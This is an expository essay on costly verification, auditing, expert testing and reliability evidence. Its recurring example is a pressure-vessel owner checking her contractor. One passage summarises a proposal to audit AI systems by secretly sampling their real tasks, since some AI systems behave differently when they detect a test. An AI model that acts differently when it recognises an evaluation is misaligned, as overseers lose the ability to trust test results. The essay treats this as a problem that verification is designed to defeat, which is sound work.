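The Department of War could have paid somebody to test Anthropic's claim about Claude's reliability, so it did not have to take the claim on trust. Economists call this costly verification, which means paying for an audit, test or inspection to find out whether a report is true. Checks cost money and can be wrong, so the owner of the pressure vessels has to choose which reports to check and find a checker she can rely on.

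### Which reports to check

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) wanted to explain why so many contracts ignore most of what happens. A bond pays the same amount whether the firm has a good year or an excellent one, and an insurance policy with a deductible pays nothing for small losses. In his model, one party has an uncertain income that only he can see, and the other party can learn it exactly if someone pays for an audit. They agree in advance which incomes will lead to an audit and how much one will pay the other in each case.

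If two unaudited reports required different payments, the informed party would always make the one with the lower payment. Every unaudited report must therefore carry the same payment. An audited report must cost him less than that payment, even including the cost of the audit, or he would never ask for an audit. Townsend showed that under fairly standard assumptions the best contract requires audits only for low incomes.

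For example, take a firm whose return is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. An audit costs the investor 5, and she needs to recover 30 on average after paying for audits. If the firm promises her a share of its return, she has to audit every time, and the share has to be 70 per cent. If it promises a fixed 40, and hands over whatever it has when it can't pay that much, she audits only returns below 40. She gets 40 with probability 0.6 and an average of 15, after paying for the audit, with probability 0.4, which averages 30 overall. Her average audit bill falls from 5 to 2.

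The investor audits the reports that excuse the firm from paying in full. The owner of the vessels would likewise check the claims that save her contractor money, such as a claim that the steel wall can be thinner or that an inspection can wait another year. But she is likely to have to pay for checks more often than the investor does. A firm that wants to pay less has to report a bad year, which may be rare, whereas a contractor that wants to do less work reports that all is well, as an honest contractor does most of the time.

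Auditing a random sample of these reports is cheaper. Suppose the firm earns either 20 or 100, owes 60 in a good year and hands over all 20 in a bad one. If it lies about a good year, it keeps 80 if it isn't audited and loses everything if it is. Telling the truth leaves it with 40, so auditing half the reports of bad years is enough to keep it honest. Townsend found that random audits can beat his fixed rule, and he accepted that this weakened his main result. His examples of random checks included bank and tax audits.

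### Freedom up to a threshold

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification*, combined checking with delegation. Their agent is biased towards high actions, and the principal can restrict the agent's choices, pay to learn what the agent knows, or both. If a check costs little enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely up to the threshold but must submit to a check to go beyond it, and the action is then set to whatever is best for the principal. Many firms similarly let managers spend up to a limit and review anything larger.

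The contractor in the margin example wants too little margin, so its threshold is a floor. Suppose its bias is 0.3 and a check costs the owner 0.04, in the same units as her losses. The best floor without checks is 0.3, which leaves her with an average loss of 0.054. Now suppose she raises the floor to 0.8 but lets the contractor ask for a smaller margin if it submits to a check, after which she sets the margin at s. The contractor will ask whenever s is below 0.8, because s is then closer than 0.8 to the margin it wants.

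She then pays for checks on 80 per cent of the vessels, and the contractor builds the rest to exactly 0.8. Her average loss is 0.0347, compared with 0.04 if she checked every vessel. She saves by not checking the most demanding vessels. For these, 0.8 is too low by at most 0.2, so the resulting loss is at most 0.2² = 0.04, the price of a check.

She would do better still if she could commit to refusing small exceptions. Building a vessel to 0.8 when it needs 0.7 loses her only 0.01, so correcting it is not worth the 0.04 that a check costs. If she allowed exceptions only for vessels that need less than 0.6, her average loss would fall to 0.0293. But a contractor with s = 0.7 might ask for a check anyway, and once she had paid for it, she would be tempted to allow 0.7. Halac and Yared find that the threshold with an escape clause is always the best arrangement for a principal who cannot commit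 to inefficient decisions after a check.

If the principal can make such commitments and checks are more expensive, she may do better to check only intermediate actions and leave both extremes unchecked. An extreme option can be safe to leave unchecked if few agents would want it unless their circumstances called for it.

The value of a check also depends on the bias. When the owner cannot commit to refusing small exceptions and the bias is 0.3, the raised floor with checks does better than the plain floor as long as a check costs less than about 0.065. At a bias of 0.1, a check must cost less than about 0.009.

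### Checking in place of payment

Sometimes several informed parties want the same thing. Suppose a company can afford to refit only one of its two plants this year. Each plant's manager knows how much a refit would reduce the danger there, but wants it however small the reduction. Head office doesn't charge its plants for refits, so it can't find out which refit would reduce danger more by asking what each manager would pay.

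*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives the best rule for problems of this type. Head office names a favoured plant and a threshold. If the other plant reports a benefit below the threshold, the favoured plant gets the refit without a check. Otherwise head office checks the higher report and grants that plant the refit only if the check confirms it.

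Suppose each plant's benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.08. The best threshold is then 0.4. When the other plant's benefit is exactly 0.4, giving the refit to the favoured plant unchecked is worth 0.5 on average, and checking the higher report is also worth 0.5 (0.58 minus the 0.08 cost). The rule yields 0.608 on average, compared with 0.587 if head office always checks the higher report and 0.5 if it never checks. A manager gains nothing by exaggerating, since an exaggerated claim wins only if it passes a check. The favoured plant will sometimes get a refit that the other one needed more, but head office accepts this because the average loss is smaller than the cost of checking.

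In that model, a manager who lies loses the refit. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a principal who can detect a false claim only after awarding the prize and can then impose only a limited penalty. With many claimants, the best rule is to draw the winner at random from a shortlist. The shortlist contains everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, because people below it have less reason to lie if an honest claim also gives them a chance. The principal chooses the winner less accurately because she cannot punish liars enough to deter them.

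### How good a check has to be

Most of these models assume that a check always reveals the truth. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose a contractor knows about a fault and can gain G by hiding it. The owner audits with probability p, the audit finds the fault with probability q, and the contractor loses F if it does. A contractor that cares only about money will not hide the fault if

p × q × F ≥ G.

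Suppose hiding the fault saves 2 million and getting caught costs 20 million. A perfect audit deters the contractor if the owner audits 10 per cent of vessels, since 0.1 × 20 million is 2 million. The required rate rises quickly as the audit gets worse.

| Chance that an audit finds the fault | Share of vessels the owner must audit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |
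| 5% | Impossible |

If an audit finds 5 per cent of hidden faults, the contractor expects to lose at most 1 million even if the owner audits every vessel, so it is still better off hiding the fault. For opaque failures, an owner therefore needs to know how accurate a check is before deciding how often to use it. Raising the penalty, F, would also help in theory, though there are limits to how high it can go.

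Repeating a weak audit helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of finding the fault. If that chance is 5 per cent, three audits together have a 14 per cent chance, which is enough to deter. But a thickness gauge will miss hydrogen damage for the same reason every time, so sending a second and third inspector with the same kind of gauge would not make the owner any more likely to find it.

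The owner can therefore gain by buying fewer but better checks. Suppose a routine inspection costs 20,000 and finds 5 per cent of hidden faults, while a specialist scan costs 200,000 and finds 80 per cent. The scan deters if she uses it on 12.5 per cent of vessels, at an average cost of 25,000 per vessel. Routine inspections of every vessel would cost 20,000 per vessel but would not deter anyone.

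False alarms weaken deterrence too. If the audit wrongly condemns a sound vessel with probability a, an honest contractor also expects to pay something, and the condition becomes

p × (q − a) × F ≥ G.

With q = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the owner has to audit 25 per cent of vessels instead of 20. An honest contractor then expects to lose 0.5 million per vessel through no fault of its own, and it will add this to its price or turn down the work. An audit that condemns sound and faulty vessels equally often gives the contractor no reason to be honest, however many vessels it condemns.

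The threat of an audit cannot deter a contractor that has never heard of hydrogen attack. The audit can still find the fault, but scanning 12.5 per cent of vessels with a method that is 80 per cent reliable finds only one fault in ten. An owner who worries more about her contractor's ignorance than its dishonesty has to pay for accurate, frequent checks.

### Who pays the checker

The analysis so far assumes that the checker reports every fault he finds, but in practice he may work for the party he is checking. If he reports each fault he finds with probability r, the owner has to multiply q by r, and even a very accurate audit may deter nobody.

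*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this over two years at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many plants to submit yearly pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly moved about half of the 473 plants to a new system, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

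Under the old system, auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while the independent readings showed that 59 per cent did, so at most about one in eight violations reached the regulator. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

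This is good evidence that a plant should not choose and pay its own auditor. It is weaker evidence about which part of the reform mattered, because the treated plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together. An owner can use random assignment and central payment for almost any kind of inspection, but the repeat readings worked because a second engineer could go back to the same chimney and measure much the same thing. If the second engineer's method can't detect a hidden fault, he will confirm the first engineer's mistake, and a bonus for accuracy will reward both of them for missing it.

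The plants' operators also knew how to pollute less once they had a reason to, whereas a contractor facing a stricter auditor may not know what to fix.

### When the checker can block the work

An independent checker has his own interests, and they matter more when nothing can go ahead without his approval. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat studied government purchasing in Punjab, Pakistan. Officers bought supplies for public offices, and monitors in a separate accounting office had to approve the purchases before the government paid for them. The monitors were supposed to prevent waste and corruption, but some held up approvals until the end of the financial year.

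The experiment included about 600 purchasing officers in 26 districts. The researchers randomly gave some officers more authority, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand. Another group could earn bonuses for good value, a third group got both changes, and the rest got neither. The team adjusted prices for each item's detailed characteristics so that it could compare similar purchases.

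Giving officers greater authority, without bonuses, reduced prices by 9 per cent with no fall in quality, so the monitor's power to block purchases was costing these offices more than it saved. The gain was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals. Bonuses had little effect on average. They worked only where the monitor didn't cause delays, presumably because an officer waiting on a slow monitor could do little to earn one.

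The result supports taking a veto away from a checker who misuses it, but it is a poor guide to vetoes over dangerous work. The officers were buying ordinary goods such as paper. A bad purchase could do fairly little harm, so the government could experiment without much risk, and the researchers could see within a year or two whether prices and quality had changed. If a company removed an engineer's power to delay the start-up of a vessel, it would see the savings just as quickly, but the harm might take ten years to appear. The change would therefore look like a success in a short trial.

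A middle course is to let the checker look at everything and report to someone else, who decides whether to stop the work. The checker then can't gain by holding up an approval. But this slows the response to a real danger, and the person who decides has to understand the report.

### Who chooses where to look

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment by the Gujarat researchers, run with the state's pollution regulator and covering 960 plants. They roughly doubled the number of inspections at half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the targets itself. If too few inspections were the main problem, this should have reduced pollution a good deal.

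Compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections found more violations, but fewer extreme ones than the inspections the regulator chose itself, and the regulator reserved costly penalties for extreme violators. In the deterrence condition, the probability of detection, p, rose, but the penalty, F, stayed close to zero for most of the plants involved.

The researchers then used a model to estimate how the regulator normally chose which plants to inspect. About half the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while the ones that looked dirtiest might get ten. The researchers estimated that inspections targeted this way reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment, but it is consistent with the weak effect of the random inspections.

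Random assignment worked well in the audit experiment and badly in the inspection experiment because it decided different things. Every plant in the audit experiment was already due for an audit, and the draw decided only who would carry it out, which removed the link between plant and auditor without wasting any information. In the inspection experiment, the draw decided which plants to visit, so inspectors could not use what they already knew. An owner could reasonably apply both results by drawing her inspectors at random and then letting them choose which vessels to examine.

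The value of letting inspectors choose what to check depends on whether they have useful suspicions. Suppose that 10 of 100 vessels have a hidden fault and the owner can afford 20 accurate inspections. If an experienced inspector can name 20 suspects that include 8 of the faulty vessels, he finds 8 faults, while a random draw of 20 finds 2 on average. Inspectors can often identify a dirty plant from its smoke, its industry or its past readings. But a vessel with fissures inside its wall may look like all the others, and then the inspector's choice is no better than a random draw.

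Inspectors with discretion over inspections also have to stay somewhat unpredictable. If a contractor knows what makes an inspector suspicious, it can avoid those signs and treat p as zero. So it makes sense to keep a few random inspections even when targeted ones find more faults.

### Keeping the sample secret

A contractor that can tell which of its work someone will check can do that part properly and neglect the rest. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a way around this for the regulation of AI systems, some of which behave differently when they detect a test. An independent auditor examines a random selection of the system's actual tasks instead of building a separate test. The auditor selects these tasks before the system goes into use and publishes the list in a locked form that nobody can read or alter. Once the system has done the tasks, the auditor judges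 them, then unlocks the list to prove that it chose them in advance.

In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system is allowed to fail on at most 5 per cent of tasks, and it passes if the auditor finds no more than 11 failures in 400. The system's true failure rate is 6 per cent. If it fails 60 per cent less often on the tests it recognises, an ordinary audit wrongly passes it 74 per cent of the time when it recognises every test and 9 per cent of the time when it recognises half. The secret sample wrongly passes it 0.2 per cent of the time. These results come from formulas and simulated systems, and nobody has yet tried the scheme on a real system.

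The method would also work outside AI. Before welding starts, an engineer who works for neither side could choose some welds at random and leave the list with a lawyer, then have those welds cut open at the end. The welder would have to treat every weld as if it were on the list. If an evaluator has predicted the failure rate, the auditor can also compare that prediction with the failure rate in the sample.

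deVadoss also deals with firms that keep trying until they pass. If an unacceptable system has a 5 per cent chance of passing each audit, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one of 20. A regulator can prevent this by setting an error budget, a limit on the total chance of a wrong pass, and using up part of it at each attempt. One version halves the permitted chance each time. Over 24 simulated attempts, it certified only 21 per cent of the systems that deserved to pass, compared with 94 per cent when the permitted chance never fell. Another version lets a firm earn back part of its budget with each pass. It certified 92 per cent, but it limits only the share of passes that are wrong, not the chance that any are.

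The proposal resembles delegation within limits. The regulator sets one error budget for the whole firm, and the firm decides how to split it among its systems. The overall guarantee holds however the firm splits the budget, so the firm can use its private knowledge of where a certificate is worth most. The firm also declares what mix of tasks its system will face, and pays a penalty if the actual mix differs. It has no say over which tasks the auditor examines or how the auditor judges them. deVadoss acknowledges that the scheme fails if the firm controls the judging.

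A random sample can still miss a fault that affects only a small part of the work. In another of the simulations, a system fails 2 per cent of the time on most types of task but 15 per cent of the time on a type that makes up one task in a hundred. The system passes a random audit of 400 tasks 85 per cent of the time. An inspector who suspected that type of task could examine it separately, which is again a reason to let knowledgeable inspectors choose some of the targets.

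The scheme also needs a judge who can recognise a failure after it has happened. A judge who knows what a methane fissure looks like can recognise one easily enough once someone has cut the weld open. But an owner who can't assess her contractor's competence may have just as much trouble assessing the judge's.

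## Telling a real expert from a pretender

An owner can test whether a contractor, or the person who checks its work, is competent by asking for predictions and comparing them with the results. For example, the contractor could state each morning the probability that an X-ray of the day's welds will show a defect. If it understands welding, its forecasts should be more accurate than a guesser's.

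The usual standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if defects turn up on 30 per cent of the days for which he said 30 per cent, on 70 per cent of the days for which he said 70 per cent, and so on. An expert who reports the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run, but so will a pretender who knows nothing about welding if he chooses his forecasts strategically.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

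Suppose first that the owner checks only whether the average forecast is close to the share of days with a defect. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how a pretender can pass this test. Each day, he adds up his past forecasts and subtracts the number of days with a defect so far. He then forecasts a 50 per cent chance of a defect if the result is zero, 100 per cent if it is negative, and 0 if it is positive. The result always stays between -0.5 and 0.5, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of days with a defect.

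A calibration test would catch the pretender, because some of the days for which he forecast a 100 per cent chance of a defect would have none. But he can pass that test too if he randomises his forecasts. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected this result without review because they thought it could not be true. It circulated for seven years before Foster and Vohra published it in *Asymptotic Calibration* in 1998.

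Hart's short proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who decides each day whether there will be a defect. The opponent may randomise and may react to earlier forecasts. The forecaster wants to keep his average calibration error small:

K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |a(d) − d|.

Here T is the number of days, n(d) is the number of days on which he forecast d, a(d) is the share of those days with a defect, and the sum runs over all the forecasts he used.

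If the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, he can work out each day's probability, round it to the nearest 10 per cent and announce the result. When he says 70 per cent, the true probability is between 65 and 75 per cent. Over enough such days, chance will shift the share of them on which the event happens by no more than about five points, so his error is at most about 10 points.

So far, this shows only that each strategy has a good reply. The next step uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a finite game, if a player can secure a certain score against any strategy he knows in advance, he also has a single randomised strategy that secures that score on average against every strategy. The forecasting game is finite because the number of days is fixed and the forecasts are rounded, so the forecaster does not need to know the opponent's strategy.

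The real cause of the defects is just one possible opponent, so the pretender does not need to know what it is either. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 0.1. The pretender does have to randomise his forecasts, because an opponent who could predict them would produce a defect whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent, and none otherwise.

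### Why a harder test does not help

Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to a very broad class of tests. They make three assumptions:

- A forecaster who reports the true probabilities will pass with a probability of, say, 95 per cent, whatever those probabilities are.
- The test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made.
- The pretender knows what the test is.

The pretender can then pass with a probability as close to 95 per cent as he likes, however the welds turn out and however much data the owner collects. If he knew the random process behind the outcomes, he could announce it and pass 95 per cent of the time, because the test has to accept the true process that often. The minimax theorem, used again here, implies that even without this knowledge he can pick a theory at random in a way that works almost as well against every sequence of outcomes.

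Heavier penalties do not screen out pretenders either. Suppose failing the test costs the forecaster 1 million. A real expert who fails 5 per cent of the time needs a fee of at least 50,000. A pretender can keep his risk of failure barely above 5 per cent, so he will take the job for barely more than 50,000.

A real expert can pass a calibration test without being candid. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies how an informed expert can distort forecasts for gain and still pass. Suppose half of all days carry a 10 per cent risk of a defect and the other half 50 per cent. A contractor that forecasts the average, 30 per cent, every day is perfectly calibrated but hides which days are riskier.

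Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 before each dry one, while another always says 50 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0 and the second has 0.25. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) explains that this score is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement term, which reflects expertise because it measures how well the forecaster sorts one kind of day from another. But the owner can't set a fixed pass mark, because if defects are as unpredictable as coin tosses, even the best expert will score 0.25.

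### Comparing rivals and restricting theories

She can, however, compare two forecasters. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) cites work, including Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), showing that a test can identify the better informed of two experts. Such tests typically also encourage both to give their most accurate forecasts. The two should forecast at the same time, because one who sees the other's forecasts first can record how often a defect followed each of them and announce that frequency as his own forecast. Foster and Hart's results in *Calibeating* imply that he will do at least as well as the other in the long run, without any expertise.

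Babichenko's own model is closer to most safety decisions, because only one party's choice takes effect. Suppose the contractor decides whether to start up each vessel, and a rival adviser says what it would have done. If the contractor keeps a vessel shut down when the adviser would have started it, nobody learns whether the vessel would have failed. A test that scores each case and averages the scores can still identify the better-informed party if the two choose at the same time, but no such test works if the contractor chooses first and the adviser can react.

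Even the test that works can harm the owner, because a contractor that wants to win it may not make the decisions that are best for the owner. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can also guarantee more than half of the benefit of the best decisions, and the owner could get half by tossing a coin.

She could instead restrict the theories that a forecaster may offer. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, consider a case with only two permitted theories. Suppose one is that defects occur on 10 per cent of days and the other is that they occur on 30 per cent. After enough days the results will show which is right, but a pretender has to guess beforehand. If an expert passes 95 per cent of the time, the pretender can't guarantee himself more than a 52.5 per cent chance of passing. But the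 owner must now turn away anyone who says 20 per cent, even if that is the true rate. And if the permitted theories include every mixture of one another, the pretender can again pass any test with a fixed number of days.

The owner could also make the contractor commit at the start to a complete theory, including its forecast after every possible run of results. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test of such theories that can't be manipulated. But they also proved that, under any test that accepts the truth, a pretender can choose a number of days in advance and very probably avoid rejection for that long. If the owner has 1,000 days of data, a pretender who planned for 1,001 very probably won't be rejected.

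Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, treat an expert as someone who knows how to find the answer. Suppose defects affect either a quarter or three-quarters of all batches. A real expert can spend 4 on a pilot study that points to the correct rate three times in four. The owner pays the contractor 37, and the contractor names the result it thinks less likely for the next batch, "defect" or "no defect". If that result occurs, the contractor pays the owner 80.

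A pretender who thinks the two results equally likely expects to pay half the time and lose 3 on average, so he should decline. An expert who starts with the same opinion runs the study, which reduces his chance of paying to 3/8, and gains 3. But a pretender who is certain that most batches have defects expects to pay only a quarter of the time and gain 17, so he accepts. The contract therefore fails to deter pretenders who are confident and wrong, though it deters those who know they are ignorant. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every pretender.

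### When the owner cannot judge the work afterwards

All these tests work only if the owner can see the outcomes. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Michael Darby and Edi Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence qualities for qualities that buyers cannot judge even after the purchase. A service with such qualities is called a credence good. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples, because the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the solution.

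Suppose a vessel is equally likely to need a patch, which costs the contractor 2, or a new section of wall, which costs 6. A working vessel is worth 10 to the owner. A new section also fixes a fault that needed only a patch. The contractor can overtreat by replacing a section that needed only a patch, or undertreat by patching a section that needed replacing. It can also overcharge by fitting a patch and billing for a new section.

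Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) sets out what prevents each of these. Liability, a duty to deliver a repair that works, prevents undertreatment. If the owner still can't tell which repair she got, the contractor will always bill for the expensive one but fit a patch whenever a patch is enough, because a patch costs less. Each vessel therefore gets the right repair, though the owner overpays for the patches.

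Verifiability means that she can prove which repair the contractor carried out, which prevents overcharging. The contractor's choice of repair then depends on its profit margins. If it earns 2 on a patch priced at 4, and 4 on a new section priced at 10, it will replace every wall. At prices of 5 and 9, it earns 3 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong repair. In theory, either liability or verifiability is enough, provided buyers are alike and must accept the repair from whoever made the diagnosis.

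Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested this in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), an experiment with 936 participants. They used the values from the example, with 10 for a solved problem, costs of 2 and 6, and both kinds of problem equally likely. Participants traded over 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. The researchers varied whether sellers were liable, whether buyers could verify the treatment, whether sellers could build a reputation and whether they competed on price.

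Liability made the market much more efficient, but verifiability had a minor effect at best, contrary to the theory. Reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it made the market more efficient only when sellers were also liable.

These results suggest that holding the contractor liable for whether the repair works is better than checking its invoices. But in the laboratory, the rules made it impossible for a liable seller to provide too little treatment. In practice, a contractor that patches over a wall's internal fissures may face no claim for ten years, and the owner must then prove that the patch caused the failure.

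### Wanting to look competent

Experts who want to seem competent may give worse advice as a result. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast considers a manager who can't observe the truth, so she judges a worker's report by comparing it with her own findings. The worker has his own evidence and some idea of what the manager thinks.

Suppose the contractor's tests suggest that a vessel needs a margin of 0.7, but the contractor has heard that the owner's engineer favours 0.5. If its bonus depends on agreeing with the engineer, it will report a figure closer to 0.5. The owner may then take the agreement as independent confirmation, although the reported figure partly reflects her own engineer's opinion. A flat fee would remove the contractor's incentive to agree, but also its reason to pay for tests. The owner avoids the problem if she can keep the engineer's figure secret until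 the contractor has reported.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006) that advice can be distorted even when the truth comes out later. Suppose that 10 per cent of vessels have a fault. Half of all inspectors are good and read a vessel correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are right 60 per cent of the time. No inspector knows which kind he is. If an inspector's reading indicates a fault, the chance that the vessel is faulty is only 25 per cent, because faults are rare and readings are right 75 per cent of the time on average.

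If an inspector sees a one-in-four chance that a vessel has a fault, his report can affect his reputation. An owner who took reports at face value would put the chance that he is a good inspector at 60 per cent after a correct report and 20 per cent after a wrong one. If he reports the fault, he will probably turn out to be wrong, and he can expect her estimate to average 30 per cent. If he calls the vessel sound, he can expect it to average 50 per cent. He therefore has a reason to call it sound, and the owner never hears about a risk that might have justified a second test.

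Comparing experts with their rivals can distort what they report. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, forecasters exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, because those who stay close to it rarely win outright.

### How much trust delegation needs

Before an owner delegates, she needs to know whether her contractor's choices will be better for her than her own. She does not have to settle whether the contractor is a real expert. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI system would choose better for someone than that person would, but their mathematics applies to any agent.

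They start from a theorem that Dorst and colleagues published in 2021 for a principal and an agent who want the same things. The principal totally trusts the agent if, for every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is her own expectation. According to the theorem, she should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent.

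To see why she needs so much trust, suppose she would expect a project to earn only 80 if she learned that the contractor expected it to earn at least 100. If she lets the contractor choose between this project and a certain 100, the contractor will choose the project whenever it expects at least 100. Each time, she will expect to earn 20 less than the certain 100, so she should keep that decision for herself.

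If the parties also want different things, the condition is even stricter. Herrmann and colleagues show that the principal would have to agree with the agent's preferences between options once she learned what it believed and wanted. Few experts could meet this standard for every decision, but a contractor that falls well short of it can still be the right party to make one kind of decision.

Suppose 20 per cent of vessels have a fault, a repair costs the owner 1, and an unrepaired fault costs her 10. If she can't tell which vessels are faulty, she should repair them all at a cost of 1 each, because repairing none would cost an average of 2 per vessel. The contractor has a test that flags 90 per cent of faulty vessels and 10 per cent of sound ones. The contractor is biased, since it gives a missed fault only half the weight that she does. It is also overconfident, because it thinks an unflagged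 vessel has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault when the true figure is 2.7 per cent.

If she delegates, the contractor repairs only the flagged vessels, which are 26 per cent of the total. It misses a fault in 2 per cent of all vessels. Her cost per vessel is 0.26 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.46, less than half what she would pay if she decided alone. But suppose some vessels stand next to a control room, where a missed fault would cost her 100.

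| Where the vessel stands | Cost of a missed fault | Owner repairs every vessel | Contractor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open yard | 10 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Next to the control room | 100 | 1.00 | 2.26 |

She should delegate the repair decisions in the yard and make the others herself. Beside the control room, the problem is the contractor's overconfidence, because it would have repaired every unflagged vessel there, despite its bias, if it had known that each had a 2.7 per cent chance of a fault. With these figures, delegating is better than repairing everything as long as a missed fault costs less than 37 times as much as a repair.

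Delegation can also change which decisions come up. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of options open to an agent its reach. A specialist that can repair a vessel without shutting down the plant may be worth hiring even if it is more biased than a general contractor. But an agent with greater reach can also have options that are much worse for the owner.

To do this calculation, the owner has to know how often the contractor's test misses a fault. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn how good an agent is by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The owner could tolerate a few missed faults in the yard while learning this, but the first one next to the control room might be a disaster.

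## Failures too rare to test for or to punish

An owner can judge a contractor by results only if failures happen often enough to count. Suppose an emergency valve fails to close with probability p each time the plant needs it, independently of the other times. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, the owner needs a run of successes that would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the failure probability were p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p.

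Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years. Regulators ask for figures like that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. The limit is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

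The vessel owner has much less experience to go on. Suppose a careful contractor's vessels rupture with probability 1 in 10,000 a year and a careless one's with probability 1 in 1,000. She runs ten vessels for ten years and none ruptures. If she began by thinking the two kinds of contractor equally likely, she should now be 52 per cent sure that hers is careful. She would need about 3,300 vessel-years without a rupture to be 95 per cent sure. A single rupture would make her 91 per cent sure that the contractor was careless, but even a careless contractor has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the decade without one.

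### More copies, more repairs, more backups

Testing many copies at once saves time, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for a single failure. Butler and Finelli think the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

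Equipment that a plant rarely needs is easier to test, provided each test is quick. If a simulated emergency takes ten minutes, 30,000 of them take about seven months and could show a failure probability of roughly 1 in 10,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume a lower probability than that for safety-critical software. A designer who needed a lower risk had to add a separate safety mechanism.

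Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a command and control system whose total testing time, after 40 failures, was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and then the testers have to start counting again.

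Backups look more promising, but they help less when they fail on the same inputs. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version gets one input in a million wrong, and the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are hard for everybody, so even teams that never meet will make mistakes on the same ones.

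Feasible testing can't establish that versions fail independently either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

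### Where the rest of the confidence comes from

Littlewood and Strigini also treat the problem as one of updating beliefs. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Suppose the observer already had other reasons to give the system an even chance of surviving b hours. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance of surviving t more hours after t₀ hours without failure becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t), so the system has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. For that figure to reach a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have given the system an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours before the test began, so the test adds almost nothing.

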